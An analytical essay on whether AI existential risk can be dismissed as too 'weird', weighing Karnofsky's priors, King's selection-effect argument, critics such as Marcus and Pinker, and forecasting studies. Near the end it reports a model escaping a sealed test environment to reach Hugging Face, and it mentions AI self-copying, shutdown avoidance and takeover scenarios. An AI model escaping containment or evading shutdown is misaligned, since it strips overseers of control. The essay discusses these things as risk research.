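Three cases make a very small class, and Yudkowsky might call it an analogy. But Garfinkel named the cases, so others could check them. Another commenter thought Bostrom's remark was only a quip, and Garfinkel agreed that it might be. He also said that the more careful the new comparisons with insects became, the less the old ones should count against them. Others can't check the class of "weird claims" in this way until someone specifies which claims belong to it.

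For the anti-weirdness heuristic to count as reference class forecasting, a speaker would need:

- a rule for what counts as weird that other people could apply without knowing how the claims turned out
- a list of past claims that sounded weird at the time, including those that now seem ordinary
- a count of how many were true
- a reason to think the new claim comes from the same bag, given who is making it and why
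- an argument for using this class instead of its rivals

A patient person could do this for street flyers in a few months. For AI risk, they might search old journals and newspapers for alarming predictions about new technologies, keep those that a fair share of the relevant specialists took seriously, and see how many came true. A commenter in an old LessWrong thread asked for a similar data set, which would list topics at particular dates, what each style of reasoning suggested, and who turned out to be right. Without such a record, "most weird claims are false" is a guess about a base rate. Anyone who relies on it should give the guess as a number, so that others can see whether it is 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000.

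## "Too wild to believe": the heuristic applied to AI risk

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the human species might be gone within five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of a "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He also praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that AI will kill everyone, "as a work of entertaining science fiction".

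Marcus also accepts that AI poses many real risks, and he praised the book for getting people to take them seriously. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but he objects that even one that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every last human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it could. Someone could answer that objection with a better explanation, but "absurd" and "fantasies" are hard to answer because they express his opinion of the idea without adding a reason for it.

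Other critics also mix reasons with ridicule. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". He also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. His longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a scene from the forecast *AI 2027*, in which an AI infects most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

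A scene like that can be preposterous even if the general danger is not small. Every added detail makes a story less likely, so any one detailed account of a catastrophe will have a low probability. But a hundred separate routes to catastrophe with a 0.2 percent chance each would add up to 20 percent, the low end of the range that Pinker attributes to Alexander. A critic needs an objection that applies to all the routes to get from "most of these scenarios are preposterous" to "this won't happen". Pinker's argument about intelligence is an objection of this kind, whether or not it is right.

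*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the anti-weirdness heuristic in its pure form, that AI risk is "fantastical and 'weird', and thus implausible". The usual reply is that this would rule out too much. *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, a reply to a left-wing writer who had dismissed the danger, points out that nuclear war and five degrees of global warming also sound like science fiction. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine Reason, makes a more careful criticism, calling Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. This raises the question of how extraordinary the evidence has to be.

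### Karnofsky's burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) tried to work out what lies behind the reaction that a claim is "too wild". He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, and he admits that this was his own first reaction. He thinks people who react this way usually have some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, her listeners think of all the startups that didn't become Google. If someone says college will be obsolete in ten years, they think of the hundreds of years in which it wasn't. On this account, the feeling reflects a prior that other people can check.

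Karnofsky's own wild claim was that this may be the most important century in human history. He gave a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would arrive by 2100. If it did, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these figures gives about a 33 percent chance that humans lose their place and a 17 percent chance that their replacement could also build such a civilisation. Karnofsky gives the range as 15 to 30 percent.

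On a simple view, the claim that this century is the most important looks absurd because there are so many centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. The prior probability that it is this one is therefore between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

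He replies that in such a long history we would be among the first people, and a civilisation's early centuries are more likely to shape the rest. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. So he finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10 percent chance that it will begin within the next 100. Either way, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 per century.

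Karnofsky says a prior of 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times too low to match his estimate, but by his own figures it is 150 to 300 times too low. To reach his estimate, he needs evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The evidence in the earlier examples, which multiplied the odds by 20, would raise the prior to only 2 percent.

To narrow the gap, Karnofsky argues that this century is unusual even among early ones. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he calculates that growth at the current rate can't last more than another 80 centuries or so. If the decisive century has to fall within this period of fast growth, there are about 82 candidates, and evidence that multiplies the odds by 14 to 35 would be enough. Karnofsky doesn't do this sum, and a sceptic could ask why fast-growing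 centuries are the right reference class. But the sum shows that much of the burden of proof depends on which centuries count as similar to ours.

Karnofsky's conclusion is also about how important this century is, not how dangerous it is. A century in which AI ends disease and settles the galaxy would be important enough to count, so someone could accept his estimate of 15 to 30 percent and still think a hostile takeover is very unlikely.

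He considers three other simple views that might make his forecast look too wild:

- **Years of failed effort.** A report that used little more than the length and scale of past AI research gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, because people had been trying only since about 1956.
- **Economic growth.** Growth has been steady at a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes Karnofsky doubt the very earliest dates, but over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated.
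- **Past hype.** Experts expected too much of AI between 1956 and 1973, but few of them predicted human-level AI in the medium term after that.

Karnofsky complains that most such arguments are "too general". Somebody has to live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude they don't. This is too harsh on a sceptic who only uses the prior as a starting point. If people in each of 1,000 centuries gave their own century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important, they would be well calibrated as a group, even though the people in that century would be surprised. The complaint applies to someone who keeps the estimate at 1 in 1,000 whatever the evidence.

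### Is every view of the future wild?

*All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, a companion essay by Karnofsky, argues that people can't avoid strangeness by rejecting his view. Someone who thinks humanity will spread through the galaxy in 100,000 years instead of this century still believes that we live at the very start of something enormous, because the two dates are less than a pixel apart on a timeline of the galaxy's history. Someone who thinks it will never happen needs to be confident that the technology is impossible, that nobody will choose to use it, that humanity will die out first, or that something else will prevent it. Karnofsky gives such obstacles a combined probability of more than 50 percent, but he would find it very odd to call them overwhelmingly likely.

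If Karnofsky is right, strangeness is a poor way to choose between these views, because they are all strange. But that doesn't show that AI will be dangerous soon. Karnofsky concedes that the 100,000-year view lacks "the same urgency for our generation". Someone who holds it can consistently think that an AI takeover by 2050 is very unlikely, because most things that might happen in the next 100,000 years won't happen in the next 25. Karnofsky's own view is strange because it puts us at an extraordinary moment, while the view that it will never happen is strange because it requires extraordinary confidence. Neither reason has much to do with whether engineers can control the AI systems they build.

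### Why bad ideas might sound like science fiction

Christopher King started from the reaction itself. In *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post, he tried to make the best case for people who find AI risk silly, although he thought the arguments for the risk were at least as strong. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

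King thinks science fiction has a good record of anticipating technology. But his most original point is that people keep repeating a bad idea only if it makes a good story. So among the ideas a person has heard of, the ones that resemble science fiction will be worse on average.

Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are correct, and that a fifth of the correct ideas and a fifth of the incorrect ones make good stories. Bob, King's sceptic, hears every correct idea, because experts discuss those, and every idea that makes a good story. He therefore hears 280 ideas, of which 36 percent are correct. Of the 200 that make good stories, only 20, or 10 percent, are correct, so Bob is right to trust those less than the other ideas he hears.

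But 10 percent is also the share of correct ideas among the original 1,000. The selection effect only removes the increase in probability an idea would normally get from having reached Bob. It can't push the probability below 10 percent. A commenter objected that if looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, an idea's appearance in science fiction shouldn't change its probability. The objection holds for ideas in general, but King is right about the ideas people have heard of. The effect also disappears for someone who would have found the idea even if it were dull, such as a researcher who read about it in technical papers.

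King's other main point is that clever theories often fail in ways nobody expected. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a similar complaint from Pinker about chains of abstract reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another". Arithmetic supports this complaint, since an argument with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely, has only a 35 percent chance of being right at every step.

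But the conclusion can be true even if the argument is wrong, and King estimated the odds of this in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky's theory implied about a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. He gave the theory a 20 percent chance of being right, and added 40 percent for the theory being wrong but catastrophe happening for some other reason. His distrust of clever theories lowered his estimate from 99 percent to 60, so he still thought catastrophe was more likely than not.

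To get lower than that, Bob needs a reason to expect things to go well by default. King suggests the long-run growth in what humans produce and consume, which has continued through 12,000 years of wars and plagues. Commenters pointed out that the curve he used stops giving meaningful predictions in 2047, and King admitted that this was a serious limitation. Karnofsky uses the same sort of growth record to argue that explosive change this century would fit the historical pattern. Another commenter warned of reference class tennis, since someone could instead point out that nearly every species has died out.

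### When to stop using the heuristic

Several commenters accepted King's heuristics for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but objected to using them after that. They argued that someone who has studied the arguments should be able to say which assumption is false or which step doesn't follow, and should otherwise move some way toward the conclusion. One commenter wrote that technical arguments should "(mostly) screen off the heuristics", meaning that the heuristics add little once someone has examined the arguments.

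The word "mostly" matters because examining a long argument is less reliable than looking out of a window, and a reader may miss the flaw. King mentioned the Marxist case that capitalism would collapse, which he supposed had seemed strong to people at the time, though another commenter had always found it vague. If arguments that look sound to you have often turned out to be wrong, you have a reason to hold back even when you can't find the mistake. How far depends on your own record with such arguments, not on how strange the conclusion is. This suits Marcus rather well, since he read the book and named the step he thinks is missing. The useful question is whether that step is missing.

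### What forecasters got wrong about AI

If people dismiss claims about AI too readily, their forecasts should underestimate AI progress. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did underestimate it. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| What AI did better than expected on | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
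|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores −3.8 and the experts' 8.6 percent scores −2.5, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored −0.7. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

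All four misses concern the same technology over the same few years, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. On other technologies, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000.

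So forecasters did not underestimate change everywhere. Perhaps they underestimated progress in AI because it sounded fantastic and overestimated it in hydrogen because that sounds like ordinary engineering, or perhaps they just knew too little about both industries. Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This gives some support to people who expect the world to change slowly, though the institute points out that many of the questions involved rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

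The tournament is even less useful for judging the danger itself, because the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. The superforecasters' record on those questions is therefore little guide to whether their low estimates of AI risk are right.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a more direct attempt to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

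Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the growing public and political attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The final medians still differed by a factor of about 200 in odds, close to the lower end of the gap that Karnofsky had to fill.

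The details suggest that the sceptics remained unconvinced after 80 hours of argument because they disagreed about what would follow from powerful AI, rather than because they failed to let the arguments screen off a first impression. Each group could summarise the other's case well, and the sceptics didn't find powerful AI too strange to expect. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 90 percent, against 88 percent for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the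 worried group's 40 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points behind these disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, and said they would raise their estimates if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. This demand is reasonable for people who think long arguments often fail, but a convincing demonstration might come too late to be useful.

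People can also disagree about what a demonstration shows. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment that engineers had meant to seal and got into the AI platform Hugging Face. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, he pointed to this episode. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) was unconvinced. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed the engineers for turning off the usual safeguards and leaving the model a route to the internet.

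The eight-week project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and the tournament's AI questions covered only a few years. Neither study measured how an idea's weirdness affected forecasts. Sceptics who expect slow change may be relying on history, a dislike of strange ideas, or both, and their forecasts alone don't show which.

Researchers could test whether style affects belief by giving two groups of forecasters an account of the same AI takeover, one written like an insurance report and the other like a thriller, and comparing their estimates. Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, observed that both styles are already in circulation. *AI 2027* describes robots scanning the brains of the dead, while in a later update the same group wrote only that "we're in a very bad position" if AI begins to improve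 itself. Comparing those two texts wouldn't be a fair test because they describe different events, and brain-scanning robots make a story less likely as well as more lurid.
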